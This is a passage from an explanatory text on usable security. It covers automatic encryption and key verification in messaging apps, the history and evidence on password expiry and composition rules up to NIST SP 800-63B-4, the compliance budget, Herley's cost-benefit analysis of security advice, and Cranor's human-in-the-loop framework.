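| Knew who could read a message | 85 percent | 83 percent |
| Knew that the tool protected messages against alteration | 81 percent | 71 percent |

The scores come from the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey. Ruoti and colleagues could be fairly confident that the versions' true averages were within ten points of each other, so the finding that the versions were about equally usable is well supported. For comparison, Mailvelope scored 34.5.

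The experiment provides much less evidence about understanding and mistakes. Participants sent sensitive information unencrypted in only six of 306 tasks, and three of those mistakes happened before they had seen any difference between the versions. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 774 participants to detect a ten-point difference on these measures. The paper nevertheless concludes that manual encryption does not help users avoid mistakes, although the data support only the weaker claim that the study found no sign that it does.

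Automatic encryption was still visible to users in this study, which limits what the result can show about invisible security. Both versions had tutorials, a distinct color for protected text and a line stating whether encryption was on. They also paused for a second and a half for each recipient while displaying "Encrypting for" and that person's address. The encryption didn't need this time. The delay was added to reassure users, because the earlier version had been so fast that its users doubted whether it had done anything.

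People did not need to see the scrambled text or encrypt messages as a separate step, but the experiment gives no reason to hide that a message is protected. PGP 9 hid this and did badly. Garfinkel had already made the same distinction in 2005, writing that the goal was "not to make security invisible" but to make it an automatic, natural result of normal computer use that a nonexpert could still understand and check.

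Private WebMail was easy to use, but in their Mailvelope paper, Ruoti and colleagues classified its original version as a form of key escrow, in which a third party can obtain users' keys, and wrote that such systems are less secure than traditional PGP. Participants rated how easy the tool was to use, and few of them would have been able to judge the difference in security.

### What messaging apps left for the user

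Messaging apps went further and removed the choice of whether to encrypt. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) explains how this works in Signal, which always uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can read the messages. When Ben registers, the app creates his keys, keeps the private ones on his phone and sends the public ones to Signal's directory. When Ana writes to him, her app fetches his public key and encrypts the message. Ana cannot pick the wrong key by mistake or forget to turn on encryption, and Ben only has to sign up.

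Automatic encryption still leaves open whether a key really belongs to the other person, a question that only three of the eight people with team keys raised in 1999. Ana's app relies on the directory for this. Suppose an attacker, traditionally called Mallory in cryptography, gains control of the directory and replaces Ben's key with her own. Ana's app then encrypts the message for Mallory, who can read it and even change the meeting place before encrypting it with Ben's real key and passing it on. Neither Ana nor Ben would see anything unusual. Yen considers such an attack very advanced and unlikely, because it would take someone inside Signal or an outsider who could defeat the security of major cloud providers.

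Signal's older protection against it is the safety number, a long number that Ana and Ben can compare when they meet or over another channel they trust. They can also scan a QR code to compare the numbers automatically. If the numbers match, they are using the same keys. They don't have to trust Signal for the check to work, but both have to take part, and it takes some planning. Meta (2023), describing the similar check in WhatsApp, called it impractical for large groups. In a group of 30 people, 435 pairs would have to compare codes.

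The experiments with email give little reason to expect that many people will do this unprompted. Garfinkel's participants responded well to a changed key, but they had just been told what it might mean, and they faced an attacker within the hour. Yen points out that on Signal a changed entry looks the same whether an attacker or the contact caused it, and legitimate changes are far more common. Attacks account for so few of the changes that a careful user who investigated every one would probably find only legitimate causes, such as a friend's new phone.

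### Automated key directories

Key transparency automates part of the check. The directory's operator records every key change in a log that only grows, so nobody can swap Ben's key for an afternoon and then erase the evidence. Each version of the log has an index, and an app finds an entry by repeatedly halving the part of the log left to search, so it examines at most about 30 entries in a log of a billion. Ben's app follows the same path through the log as Ana's, so it checks the same entries that hers relies on.

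This would be useless if Mallory could keep two logs, one with the true key for Ben and one with the false key for Ana. Independent auditors therefore watch the log grow and sign each version only once, and the apps reject a version without a valid signature. The auditors can confirm that everybody sees the same log, but not that a new entry for Ben is genuine, because a properly added false entry looks like any other. Ben's app has to catch a false entry by looking up his own entry regularly. Ana's app also has to check Ben's entry again later, in case Mallory inserted a false key and then restored the real one.

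Meta announced a key transparency system for WhatsApp in April 2023 and extended the method to Messenger's encrypted chats in November 2025 (Meta, 2025). Signal followed on August 11, 2026, after what CyberInsider's *Signal adds auto key verification to detect encryption key tampering* describes as limited testing since earlier in the year. Yen names the internet company Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits as Signal's auditors, while Trail of Bits (2026) counts three. Trail of Bits wrote its own auditing software from scratch, which makes it less likely to copy a mistake in Signal's code and so fail to detect it.

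Signal automatically checks Ana's own entry in the key directory, but she has to start the check of Ben's. She opens his profile, goes to the safety number screen and taps "Verify automatically". This is far easier than arranging a meeting, but she still has to know the button exists and care enough to use it. The check also works only if her phone has Ben's current phone number, which it may not if the two connected by username. It confirms which key belongs to an account, not who controls the account, so if Mallory has completely taken over Ben's account, the directory lists her key and Ana's check can succeed.

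Even when everything works, the system detects tampering only after it has happened. Ben's app looks up his entry at intervals, so Mallory might read messages until the next check. Whitten and Tygar's barn door property applies to those messages, because a later warning cannot make them secret again. The log is still a deterrent, since swapping a key leaves a permanent record.

Signal and Meta have kept manual comparison for cases the software cannot settle. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* recommends it when the automatic check becomes unavailable, for example because a contact has changed phone numbers. Meta recommends it when WhatsApp's automatic check indicates that a connection may not be secure. Users may therefore have to compare codes for the first time while someone is actually reading their messages.

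## Passwords and the rules users could not follow

Saltzer's 1974 paper on Multics called for protection that people would apply routinely and automatically. It also recommended that the system choose passwords at random and give them expiry dates. Random choice defeats an intruder who guesses names and birthdays, and expiry limits how long a stolen password works. But both measures burden the user's memory. Someone who has finally learned "qv7tmx2k" has to memorize another password a few months later. Saltzer and Schroeder conceded in 1975 that people tend to write such passwords down.

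Organizations later adopted about half of this advice, setting expiry dates but mostly letting people choose their own passwords. To make up for the lost randomness, they added composition rules, which require certain kinds of characters, such as a digit or a symbol. Letting people choose also changed what expiry could achieve, since that depends on how the next password is chosen.

### What people chose without rules

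*Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979) showed why administrators wanted password rules. Morris and Thompson worked on the Unix time-sharing system at Bell Laboratories and collected 3,289 passwords from users who could choose any password they liked.

| Kind of password | Number |
|---|---|
| One character | 15 |
| Two characters | 72 |
| Three characters | 464 |
| Four letters or digits | 477 |
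| Five letters, all capitals or all lower-case | 706 |
| Six lower-case letters | 605 |
| Others found in dictionaries and lists of names | 492 |
| None of these | 458 |

An attacker could easily find 86 percent of the passwords in the sample. A PDP-11/70, a minicomputer of the time, needed 1.25 milliseconds to test a guess. It could try every combination of five lower-case letters in four hours and a 250,000-word dictionary in five minutes. The dictionary search alone found about a third of the passwords.

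In the early 1960s, Morris was using a time-sharing system at MIT when a software error swapped two files and printed everybody's password on every terminal at sign-in. Unix therefore stored only a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is very hard to reverse. When a user signs in, the system hashes the typed password and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the hashes can mount an offline attack, hashing guesses and looking for a match, and only computing power limits him. In an online attack, he types guesses into the real sign-in page, which can lock him out after a few failures.

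Morris and Thompson made the hash slower to compute. They also changed the program for setting passwords so that it asked for a longer one if the user typed fewer than six letters, or fewer than five characters of mixed kinds. Users could still choose an easily guessed password, such as a spouse's name.

They also described an installation that assigned its users random passwords of eight lower-case letters and digits. Searching all such strings would have taken 112 years, but the random number generator had so few possible starting values that a friendly user found every password in about one minute of machine time.

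The computer scientist Stuart Schechter blames Morris and Thompson for decades of bad password rules. Willison (2024), in *21st November 2024*, summarizes his argument that they promoted rules without testing whether the rules helped, and that hashing then hid people's choices from the administrators who might have noticed the failure. The complaint about testing is fair, because Morris and Thompson reported what people chose before their new prompts but not afterwards. Still, their prompts were much milder than the rules that followed, and they wanted security "at minimal inconvenience to the users". Schechter wants systems to encrypt passwords with a public key so that researchers holding the private key could study them. That would provide the missing evidence, but a thief who obtained the private key could read every password.

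### When rules clash with memory and work

Official advice grew stricter. A 1985 US Defense Department guideline still recommended machine-generated passwords with a limited lifetime, but later rules mostly regulated passwords people made up. According to *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, earlier guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) favored strict complexity rules, regular resets and limits on reuse.

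In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse asked why employees broke password rules. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire and held 30 in-depth interviews, and concluded that the rules did not suit people's memory or the way they worked. Half of the questionnaire respondents used a common element to link their passwords, and many, when required to change a password, went from name1 to name2 to name3. Frequent changes also led people to write passwords down or choose very simple ones.

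An employee who changes his password from name1 to name2 has obeyed the rule in the only way he can sustain. Researchers later called the limited effort that people will put into security rules before they start to evade them the "compliance budget". The study relied on what people said about themselves, so it explains their behaviour better than it measures it. It also did not establish how easily an attacker could exploit the links between passwords. For example, passwords based on the names of different cousins are linked, but a stranger could not easily guess the next one.

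The burden of password rules grew with the number of accounts a person had. In 2007 Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft published measurements from software that ran on half a million people's computers over three months. The average user had about 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, so each password served about four sites. If every account had required a new password every 90 days, that user would have had to invent about 100 a year. Reuse was still common in a later study of 154 people, who had exactly the same password as elsewhere on 67 percent of their accounts (cited in Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2018, *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*).

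### Why forced expiry fails

Expiry made more sense when computers were slow. If a thief needed several months to crack a password from a copied file of hashes, a monthly change meant that the password was usually out of date by the time he found it. The random eight-character passwords took 112 years to search, so a thief who started on the day the user received one had about one chance in 1,344 of finding it within a month. A modern attacker who can test ten billion hashes a second would search all the possibilities in under five minutes, which is too fast for any schedule of changes.

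The remaining argument for expiry is that it locks out an intruder who already has the password and is quietly using it. This succeeds only if the intruder cannot work out the next password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this with real passwords from the University of North Carolina. Students, faculty and hospital employees there used a single account for email, payroll and other services, and had to change its password every three months. A new password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol, and could not be one the user had chosen in the past year.

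The university gave the researchers 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts, without the account names. Each account had four to 15 successive passwords. The researchers cracked the hashes mostly with dictionary-based methods and recovered 31,075 passwords. They kept the 7,752 accounts in which they had an old password and at least one later hash to attack. For each account, they picked a cracked password at random, treated it as stolen, and tried to find a randomly chosen later one.

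Their program made small edits to the stolen password, such as changing a digit, capitalizing a letter or moving a symbol from the end to the beginning. The main list had 534 edits, and the program could combine up to three of them. The order of the guesses matters, especially if the attacker gets only a few. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the best order is computationally intractable in general, so their program instead repeatedly chose the edit, or sequence of edits, that solved the most accounts still unsolved. The researchers used four fifths of the accounts to set this order and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the groups until every account had been tested.

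| Edits allowed | Sequences to search | Later passwords found |
|---|---|---|
| One | 534 | 25 percent |
| Up to two | 285,690 | 37 percent |
| Up to three | About 153 million | 41 percent |

Even the longest of these searches averaged less than three seconds per password found. Most of the vulnerable passwords were one edit away from the stolen one.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker has stolen the password "harbor!27" from Dana, a payroll clerk. He might begin with these guesses.

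| Guess | Edit to the stolen password |
|---|---|
| harbor!28 | Raise the last digit by one |
| harbor!277 | Repeat the last digit |
| harbor!278 | Add the next digit in sequence |
| Harbor!27 | Capitalize the first letter |
| harbor!2& | Replace 7 with the symbol on the same key |

If Dana changed her password from "harbor!27" to "harbor!28", an attacker who knows the old password would succeed on his first guess. If she chose "Harbor!28", he would need to make two edits. Without the old password, he would face about 630 quadrillion possible strings of nine keyboard characters, about four billion times as many as the longest search in the study. Dana's new password satisfies every rule. The university's system could check that she had not used it in the past year, but comparing stored hashes would not show that it resembles the old one, because the hashes of similar passwords look nothing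 alike.

For online attacks, Zhang and colleagues used only the 50 most successful edits. A single edit from this list produced 17 percent of the later passwords, after fewer than five guesses on average. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea*, repeats the common summary that the program cracked 17 percent of accounts in fewer than five attempts. But that number of attempts was an average, and some accounts took more. The program cracked 13 percent of accounts if the site locked them after five guesses, and 18 percent if it allowed ten.

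The 41 percent figure excludes accounts whose passwords the researchers could not crack at all. If none of those accounts had been vulnerable to the edits, the share across the whole collection would have been about 31 percent. An attacker with a better list of edits, however, would succeed more often. Among people who had already made one new password by editing an old one, the program found 63 percent of the later passwords.

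Stronger passwords were sometimes less safe. The researchers divided the accounts into fifths by the estimated strength of their passwords. The program found 54 percent of the later passwords in the weakest fifth and 22 percent in the next, but between 40 and 44 percent in each of the three strongest. The researchers suggested that people who had worked hard on a good password were unwilling to do it again three months later. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, strict composition rules make expiry less useful.

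### How much harm expiry does

The evidence is mixed for the stronger claim, made by many critics, that expiry makes passwords weaker. Zhang and colleagues could not test it because they had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry. Habib and colleagues surveyed American workers online about their workplace passwords and analyzed 356 responses. People who had to change their passwords did not report choosing simpler ones, reusing passwords more often or getting locked out more often. But they commonly added digits to the old password, so the new one was probably no stronger. These are again self-reports, and few employees would want to admit to a bad password.

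Habib and colleagues cite a NIST survey of 4,573 Department of Commerce employees, who had an average of nine work passwords each. The survey estimated that an employee spent 12.4 hours a year changing passwords under a 90-day schedule and 18.6 hours under a 60-day schedule. Both figures come to about three hours for each round of changes, or 20 minutes per password.

Expiry can also help attackers deceive the help desk. Cryptosmith's *Password Expiration Considered Harmful* describes an attacker who calls in, sounding panicked, and claims that his password no longer works. The help desk lets him in. If dozens of employees forget their new passwords every Monday, his call will not seem unusual.

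Even so, participants in a separate survey by Habib and colleagues, with 339 usable responses, rated periodic password changes as important, though less so than using a complex password, storing it safely and not reusing it. The researchers took this as a sign that people absorb security advice they hear repeatedly, even when little evidence supports it. If so, employers could also teach them better advice.

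### Composition rules

Composition rules fail for much the same reason. Eight lower-case letters allow 209 billion combinations, while eight characters chosen from all 95 printable ones allow 6.6 quadrillion, about 32,000 times as many. But the gain is this large only if people use the extra characters unpredictably. *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to NIST's current guideline, notes that a user who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" if a site requires a capital letter, a digit and a symbol.

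An attacker can copy this habit by taking a dictionary of 250,000 words, capitalizing each one, and adding every combination of one digit and one of 32 symbols. That makes 80 million guesses, which a computer testing ten billion a second would finish in under a hundredth of a second.

Such rules do not guarantee that a password is hard to crack. The North Carolina passwords all had to contain a letter, a digit and a symbol, yet Zhang and colleagues cracked 61 percent of them on two computers. We cannot tell how much worse the passwords would have been without the rules, because there was no comparison group of similar users who had none. The rules may have stopped people from choosing a single letter, as some early Unix users did, but a length requirement would have done that too.

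### The official reversal

NIST abandoned its old password rules in June 2017 with a new edition of its guideline, SP 800-63B. Mike Garcia, who had directed the agency's identity program, explained the change in NIST's *Easy Ways to Build a Better P@$5w0rd*. He wrote that the mathematics of a strong password had not changed, but that NIST had based its new recommendations on recent data about how people coped with security. The old rules had driven people to choose predictable passwords, reuse them and write them on sticky notes.

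The 2017 edition required user-chosen passwords to have at least eight characters but only recommended against composition rules, according to the text quoted in the Japanese blog post *パスワードの定期変更は行うべき?行わないべき?②* (2018). It also said that services "should not" require periodic changes. The 2025 revision, SP 800-63B-4, turned both recommendations into prohibitions and raised the minimum length for a password used alone. The table gives its main provisions, from NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*. A password manager is a program that stores passwords and fills them in for the user.

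| Subject | Required | Recommended | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 15 characters if the password is the only proof of identity; at least 8 if the user always needs another proof as well | Allow at least 64 characters | Checking only part of the password |
| Composition | No character mix | Accept spaces, all printable keyboard characters and other alphabets | Demanding mixtures of character types |
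| Expiry | Force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password | No schedule | Requiring periodic changes |
| Blocklist | Compare the whole new password with a list of common, expected and compromised ones; reject a match and explain why | Make the list long enough to cover what an attacker could guess before the site locks him out | Matching only words or fragments inside the password |
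| Password managers | Allow them, including automatic filling | Allow pasting | Blocking them |

Services must also limit the number of failed sign-in attempts and help users choose a strong password. They must not ask users for the name of their first pet when they choose a password, or show a password hint to anyone who has not signed in.

The guideline binds only US government systems, and other bodies were slower to change. Habib and colleagues pointed out that in 2018 the payment card industry's security standard and the international standard ISO/IEC 27002 still recommended regular changes. MIT's computer science laboratory now follows the NIST revision. According to MIT CSAIL's *pass-requirements*, the laboratory requires 15 characters and forces people with older, weaker passwords to change them only after a compromise. After one such incident, it expired all passwords from before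 July 2019.

Long passwords can be predictable, just like passwords that satisfy composition rules. Garcia recommended passphrases and calculated that six words chosen from a vocabulary of 19,000 would take about a million times as much work to guess as ten random characters. That is correct if the words are random, but he came up with his example, "blender vent sauté pendant red chair", by looking around his kitchen. An attacker who guessed the theme and needed only 200 kitchen words would have 64 trillion combinations to try, far fewer than for ten random characters. Someone whose favorite password is "password" can also meet a 15-character minimum by typing it twice, and a blocklist would stop him only if it contained "passwordpassword".

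### Which parts of the old rules survive

The best argument for expiry is that it can lock out an intruder nobody has noticed. NIST now requires a change when there is evidence of a compromise, but a thief who only reads someone's mail may leave none. In the North Carolina study, 59 percent of later passwords withstood the offline attack and 87 percent withstood five online guesses, so expiry would have locked out many intruders, at least if they tried nothing else. But they could have had up to three months of access first, and expiry would not have helped against a thief who emptied an account on the first day. None of these studies counted how many unnoticed intrusions expiry ended, so nobody can weigh that benefit precisely against 12 hours of work per employee each year.

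Periodic changes work better for a secret that people do not invent themselves. Some Unix installations required an extra code before sign-in, and Morris and Thompson noted that changing it would probably shut out anyone who knew only the old one. If an administrator picks the new code at random, a former employee cannot derive it from the old one.

Composition rules still have defenders. In the comments on *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules* (Schneier, 2024), a reader asked whether a mixture of characters might make a password harder to steal by looking over someone's shoulder. It might, but users could get the same benefit by hiding the screen, and they would still respond to the rule with passwords like "Password1!". The old policy was right to refuse passwords that attackers try early, but a blocklist does this directly, without rejecting a long random password for lacking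 a digit.

Saltzer's recommendation of random passwords has held up best. If the new password is random, an attacker can't work it out by editing the old one. In 1974 users had to remember such passwords themselves, but a password manager can now generate and store them. NIST lists machine-generated random passwords among the measures that work better than complexity rules. One scientist who commented on Garcia's post had 50 sign-ins for work and probably more than 100 at home, and expected to have to write any passphrases down. For that many accounts, a password manager is more realistic than better advice about memorable words.

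Even a long, random password does not protect someone who types it into a fake website. NIST states that passwords are not phishing-resistant. Phishing resistance requires a different kind of credential, such as a passkey, which uses a key pair bound to one website.

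## What security effort costs users, and when refusing it is rational

An employee can spend many hours a year changing passwords, and may also have to encrypt files, install updates and lock the screen whenever they leave their desk. The people who write these security rules usually consider them one at a time, but the employee has to follow all of them.

### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) reported interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not comply with security policies. The employees weighed the benefits of complying against the drawbacks, both for themselves and for the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that a company should manage its employees' limited effort as it manages money.

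According to Sasse's *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burdens people consider include physical and mental effort, delays to their real work, and having to restart a task after a security step fails. They weigh these against the risk of punishment and the risk that the company will lose money or its reputation, each discounted by how likely it seems. The burden employees perceived mattered more than the burden an observer could measure. A two-minute encryption step in the middle of a customer call may therefore use up more of an employee's budget for security effort than ten minutes of updates on a quiet Friday.

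The perceived load also adds up across tasks, so the effect of a new rule depends on the rules already in force. Suppose Dana, the payroll clerk, will put up with 20 minutes of security work a day, and the existing rules take 18. Her company now tells her to encrypt every file she emails, which takes another five. The security manager thinks five minutes is reasonable, and it would be if Dana had no other rules. The model predicts that she will either ignore the new rule or follow it and drop an old one, such as locking her screen. If she drops an old one, the manager may count the encryption rule as a success because he checks only whether files are encrypted.

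Sasse describes one employee who spends 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Some people defeat screen locks with "mouse-jigglers", devices that keep the mouse moving so the computer never seems idle. Others stop answering email from home or don't take a company laptop, which breaks no rule but means the employer gets less work from them.

Beautement and colleagues argue that a company can raise the point at which people stop complying if it understands how they decide whether to comply. They argue that it can also save people's limited willingness to comply for the rules that matter most. On this view, dropping a useless rule could improve compliance with the remaining ones.

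Seventeen interviews can show what kinds of reasons people have, but not how large the budget is or whether compliance falls suddenly at a limit or declines gradually. The budget also has no agreed unit. If a researcher concludes that it has run out whenever somebody breaks a rule, the theory can explain any result. Sasse described laboratory work, then under way, to measure perceived effort with a workload questionnaire adapted from NASA, which could make the idea testable. The claim about costs has better support. In *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) found from 126 employee interviews that conflict with productive work was the main reason for non-compliance.

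### Herley's calculation

The compliance budget explains why people stop following rules. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that they are often right to stop. Everyone who follows a piece of security advice pays for it in time, usually every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. In his terms, advice is worthwhile for users as a group only if

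c < r × p × H,

where c is the time the advice costs each user in a year, p is the share of users who fall victim in a year, r is the fraction of those cases that the advice prevents, and H is the time each victim loses.

One of his examples is the advice to detect phishing by reading web addresses. At first, users only had to suspect addresses made of numbers. Criminals then registered misspelled names, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, so users had to check spelling too. Next, they put a bank's correct name at the front of a longer address, and users had to learn that the part near the end shows who controls the site. The rules also had exceptions, because some real banks used addresses that did not contain their names.

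Herley supposed that reading addresses takes a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year. He used an estimate from earlier research that 0.37 percent of users fall victim to phishing each year, and assumed that each victim spends ten hours sorting out the damage. The average loss is then 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or 2.22 minutes per user per year. Even if the advice prevented every attack, following it would take 164 times as much of users' time as phishing does. The table shows how the result changes with different inputs.

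| Inputs | Cost per user per year | Time saved per user per year | Cost ÷ saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herley's | 365 minutes | 2.22 minutes | 164 |
| Advice prevents only half of the attacks | 365 minutes | 1.11 minutes | 329 |
| Clean-up takes 100 hours | 365 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 16 |
| Clean-up takes 100 hours, and ten times as many victims | 365 minutes | 222 minutes | 1.6 |
| Herley's harm, but five seconds of checking a week | 4.3 minutes | 2.22 minutes | 2 |
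| Five seconds a week, and clean-up takes 100 hours | 4.3 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 0.2 |

The conclusion would hold even if the estimate of harm were off by a factor of a hundred. It is much more sensitive to the figure of a minute a day, which Herley did not measure. Someone who checks the address only before typing his bank password might need a few seconds a week, once he has learned how. For him the benefit is close to the value of the time spent, and the advice could easily be worth following. The calculation is therefore a good argument against telling people to inspect every link, but a weak one against a quick check when the risk is greatest.

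Herley also made a slip that favors the advice. He wrote that advice that halves the risk of phishing is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.36 seconds a day. The correct limit is 0.18 seconds, because 0.36 seconds is the limit for advice that eliminates the risk.

He reached a similar result with money. He and Florêncio had estimated US phishing losses at 60 million dollars a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million online adults. Banks refunded most of these losses. Under US rules, even a careless customer was liable for at most 50 dollars if they reported an unauthorized transfer within two days of discovering it. So an individual user had even less reason to make an effort than users as a group.

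### Objections and replies

A careless user can also harm other people. Liu, Wang and Camp, in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, describe trusted employees whose inattention lets an outsider use their privileges, for example by turning a weak password into full control of a system. Herley's time calculation counts only what the victim loses, so it can undervalue advice that protects an employer or a colleague. Refusing that advice can still be rational for employees, because the more of the harm falls on others, the less they gain by preventing it. To change this, Liu and colleagues propose a "risk budget", which gives employees an incentive to stay within the level of risk their organization accepts.

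Herley may also have undercounted the losses. He acknowledged that phishing makes people afraid to bank online and damages companies' reputations, but his estimate left out both effects. In another calculation, he took a PayPal executive's figure for total fraud, 41 basis points (0.41 percent), wrote it as 0.49 percent, and applied it to PayPal's revenue to get a loss of about 13 cents per user. Payment companies usually state fraud as a share of the money they handle, which is far larger than their revenue. If the executive's figure was a share of the money PayPal handled, the loss per user was many times higher.

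His treatment of password reuse has a similar gap. He considered passwords stolen by phishing or by a dishonest employee, but not an outsider who copies a site's password file, cracks the hashes and tries the recovered passwords on other sites. Using a different password for each site protects against that attack, so he was too quick to call the benefit minor.

Herley replies to such complaints that people who give security advice should have to show that it is worth users' effort. For most attacks, nobody knew how many users became victims, or whether those who followed the advice did better. His demand is fair, but missing data doesn't show that the advice is worthless. His case is strongest for phishing, where he had an estimate and a wide margin for error.

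An average can also obscure rare but very large losses. For a minute of effort a day to be worthwhile at Herley's victim rate, the average victim would have to lose about 1,640 hours, or roughly 24,000 dollars at the 14.50 dollars an hour he used for users' time. His figures for phishing imply a direct loss of about 90 dollars per victim. But Dana can send out a whole company's wages, and a single mistake at work could easily cost more than 24,000 dollars. People may also reasonably pay more than their average loss to avoid ruin, as they do when they buy insurance. Herley answers that security advisers quote the worst case for every threat. For phishing, the worst case is about 270 times the average harm, and no user has the time to guard against the worst case for dozens of threats.

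The last objection is that losses may be low because people follow the advice. If recovering from phishing takes ten hours, spending a minute a day checking web addresses is worthwhile only if at least 61 percent of users would otherwise fall victim each year, which is implausible. The objection is stronger against Herley's claim about browser certificate errors, which appear when a site cannot properly prove its identity. He found no evidence that such an error had ever saved anyone, but he also wrote that attackers avoided certificates so they wouldn't trigger one. Warnings can therefore be useful by deterring attackers, even if every warning that users see is a false alarm.

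### Did users actually do the sum?

Even if the arithmetic is right, it does not show that people refuse advice for that reason. West (2008) attributes insecure behaviour to the way people think about risk, which can lead them to undermine security by accident. Employees use rules of thumb and settle for what seems good enough, according to *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020). In Garfinkel's email experiment, most participants overlooked a misspelled address rather than deciding that checking it was a waste of time. Herley's claim that users understand risks better than experts is therefore too strong. Users can end up making a sensible amount of effort overall and still spend it on the wrong things.

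Herley added a note saying that he did not want users to ignore all advice. He recommended retiring outdated advice, ranking the rest, and aiming training at the people most at risk. One program he cited, PhishGuru, taught people about phishing just after they had responded to a fake phishing message, so it took no time from anyone else. By contrast, the US government's list of security tips for ordinary users had 51 entries, each leading to at least a page of text.

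Ranking security advice has proved difficult. In 2020 Elissa Redmiles and colleagues reviewed advice published on the web and found that experts considered most of it effective and together named far more top priorities than any user could follow. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) offers a formal method for identifying the costs and benefits of each piece of advice to users and organizations. This could help rank advice, but the method still needs the data on actual harm that Herley found missing.

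### Must security and ease of use be traded?

Herley treated the effort a rule requires as fixed and asked whether that effort was worthwhile. A designer can instead try to reduce the effort, though researchers disagree about whether doing so necessarily weakens security.

One side sees a trade-off between security and usability, because a barrier that slows down an attacker usually slows down the user as well. *Modelling the human and technological costs and benefits of USB memory stick security*, by Beautement, Coles and colleagues, treats a company's security decisions as trade-offs of this kind. Encrypting a memory stick keeps its contents confidential but makes them less available, for instance when a salesman forgets the password at a client's office. The researchers compare their model to the ones central banks use to set interest rates, where improving one outcome can worsen another.

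Ka-Ping Yee and Donald Norman, who work on interface design, argue that good design can improve both security and usability, and that much of the conflict between them arises because developers add security to a finished product. For example, a word processor may have permission to read every file on a computer. The system could instead let it read only the files that the user picks in the "Open" window. This would add no work for the user, and a malicious program could read much less. As early as 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs included both goals in his six requirements for a military cipher, which had to be practically unbreakable and easy to use without mental strain or a long list of rules.

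*Stupid Security Tricks* (Schneier on Security, 2009) describes a British health service that lost an encrypted memory stick with the password attached to it. Both sides could cite this case, because encryption made the stick harder to use, but that difficulty also defeated the protection. An easier way to unlock the stick would probably have made it safer.

An experiment would support Yee and Norman if people did the same work with two mechanisms and the easier one stopped at least as many attacks. Karat's redesign at IBM provides only half of this evidence, because she measured ease of use but not resistance to attack. A set of well-designed alternatives would support the trade-off if every reduction in effort let more attacks succeed. One badly designed product proves neither view, because a designer may be able to make it both easier to use and more secure.

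Passfaces, which has people sign in by recognizing faces instead of typing a password, shows why researchers have to measure both. Sasse reports that people remembered the faces very well until they had to learn more than one set. Signing in also took too long for brief tasks, and people's choices were easy to guess. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor cites a study in which students tended to pick attractive faces of their own race, so an attacker who knew a student's race and gender needed far fewer guesses.

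The two positions are compatible if they describe different stages of design. A company that locks screens after a delay has to choose between security and convenience, because a shorter delay gives intruders less time but makes employees sign in more often. A sensor that locked the screen when the employee walked away could improve both, but once designers had made full use of it, they would face a new trade-off. Past a certain point, stricter rules stop improving security because people start using mouse-jigglers to keep their screens unlocked. The record on passwords suggests that many organizations had passed that point.

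### Cranor's framework

Cranor's 2008 paper is about systems with a "human in the loop", which depend on a person to perform a task critical to security. She proposes four steps, which designers can use before building a system or after it has failed. The table applies them to a company's password policy, one of her two case studies. Single sign-on lets an employee reach many systems by signing in once.

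| Step | What the designer does | Password policy |
|---|---|---|
| Task identification | Lists every point where security depends on a person | Employees must create acceptable passwords, remember them without notes, and keep them secret |
| Task automation | Tries to remove all or part of each task | Single sign-on or a password vault leaves fewer passwords to remember |
| Failure identification | Works out how people could fail at the remaining tasks | Employees cannot remember many random-looking passwords, and may see little reason to try |
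| Failure mitigation | Changes the system or supports the people | The company reduces the number of passwords, reconsiders forced changes and explains its rules |

After listing the tasks, the designer first asks whether a person needs to do them. Early antivirus programs asked users what to do about every virus they found. Later ones repaired or isolated infected files by default, because few users could make a better decision than the software. But a person who knows that a colleague never sends invoices may recognize a suspicious attachment that a program would accept. Cranor recommends giving people only the tasks that depend on such knowledge, or those where automation would be too expensive, slow or restrictive.

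For the tasks that remain, she provides a checklist based on research into warnings. For each message, such as a warning or a policy, the designer asks whether people notice it, understand it, remember it when they need it, want to act on it, and are able to. The remedy depends on which of these fails. More training may help an employee who misunderstands the password policy, but not one who understands it and cannot memorize 25 random passwords.

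Even willing and capable people can make errors, which Cranor, following the psychologist James Reason, divides into mistakes, lapses and slips. A mistake is carrying out a wrong plan correctly, such as opening an attachment because it came from a friend when a virus on the friend's computer sent it. Forgetting a step is a lapse, and pressing the wrong button is a slip. Clearer instructions can prevent some mistakes, reminders help with lapses, and a better arrangement of buttons helps with slips.

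Cranor presents the framework as a checklist, not a precise model of human thought, and leaves to future research whether it helps engineers. The framework examines tasks one at a time, so a designer could find each of ten security tasks clear, useful and easy, and still exhaust the compliance budget of the person who has to do all ten. The designer would need to add up the effort of all the person's security tasks, including those required by systems other people designed.

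Designers can repeat the four steps, which matters most for automation. They may at first reject an automatic check because it makes too many errors. If tests then show that people make even more errors at the same task, Cranor suggests reconsidering the automatic check.

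## Browser warnings and the fading of attention

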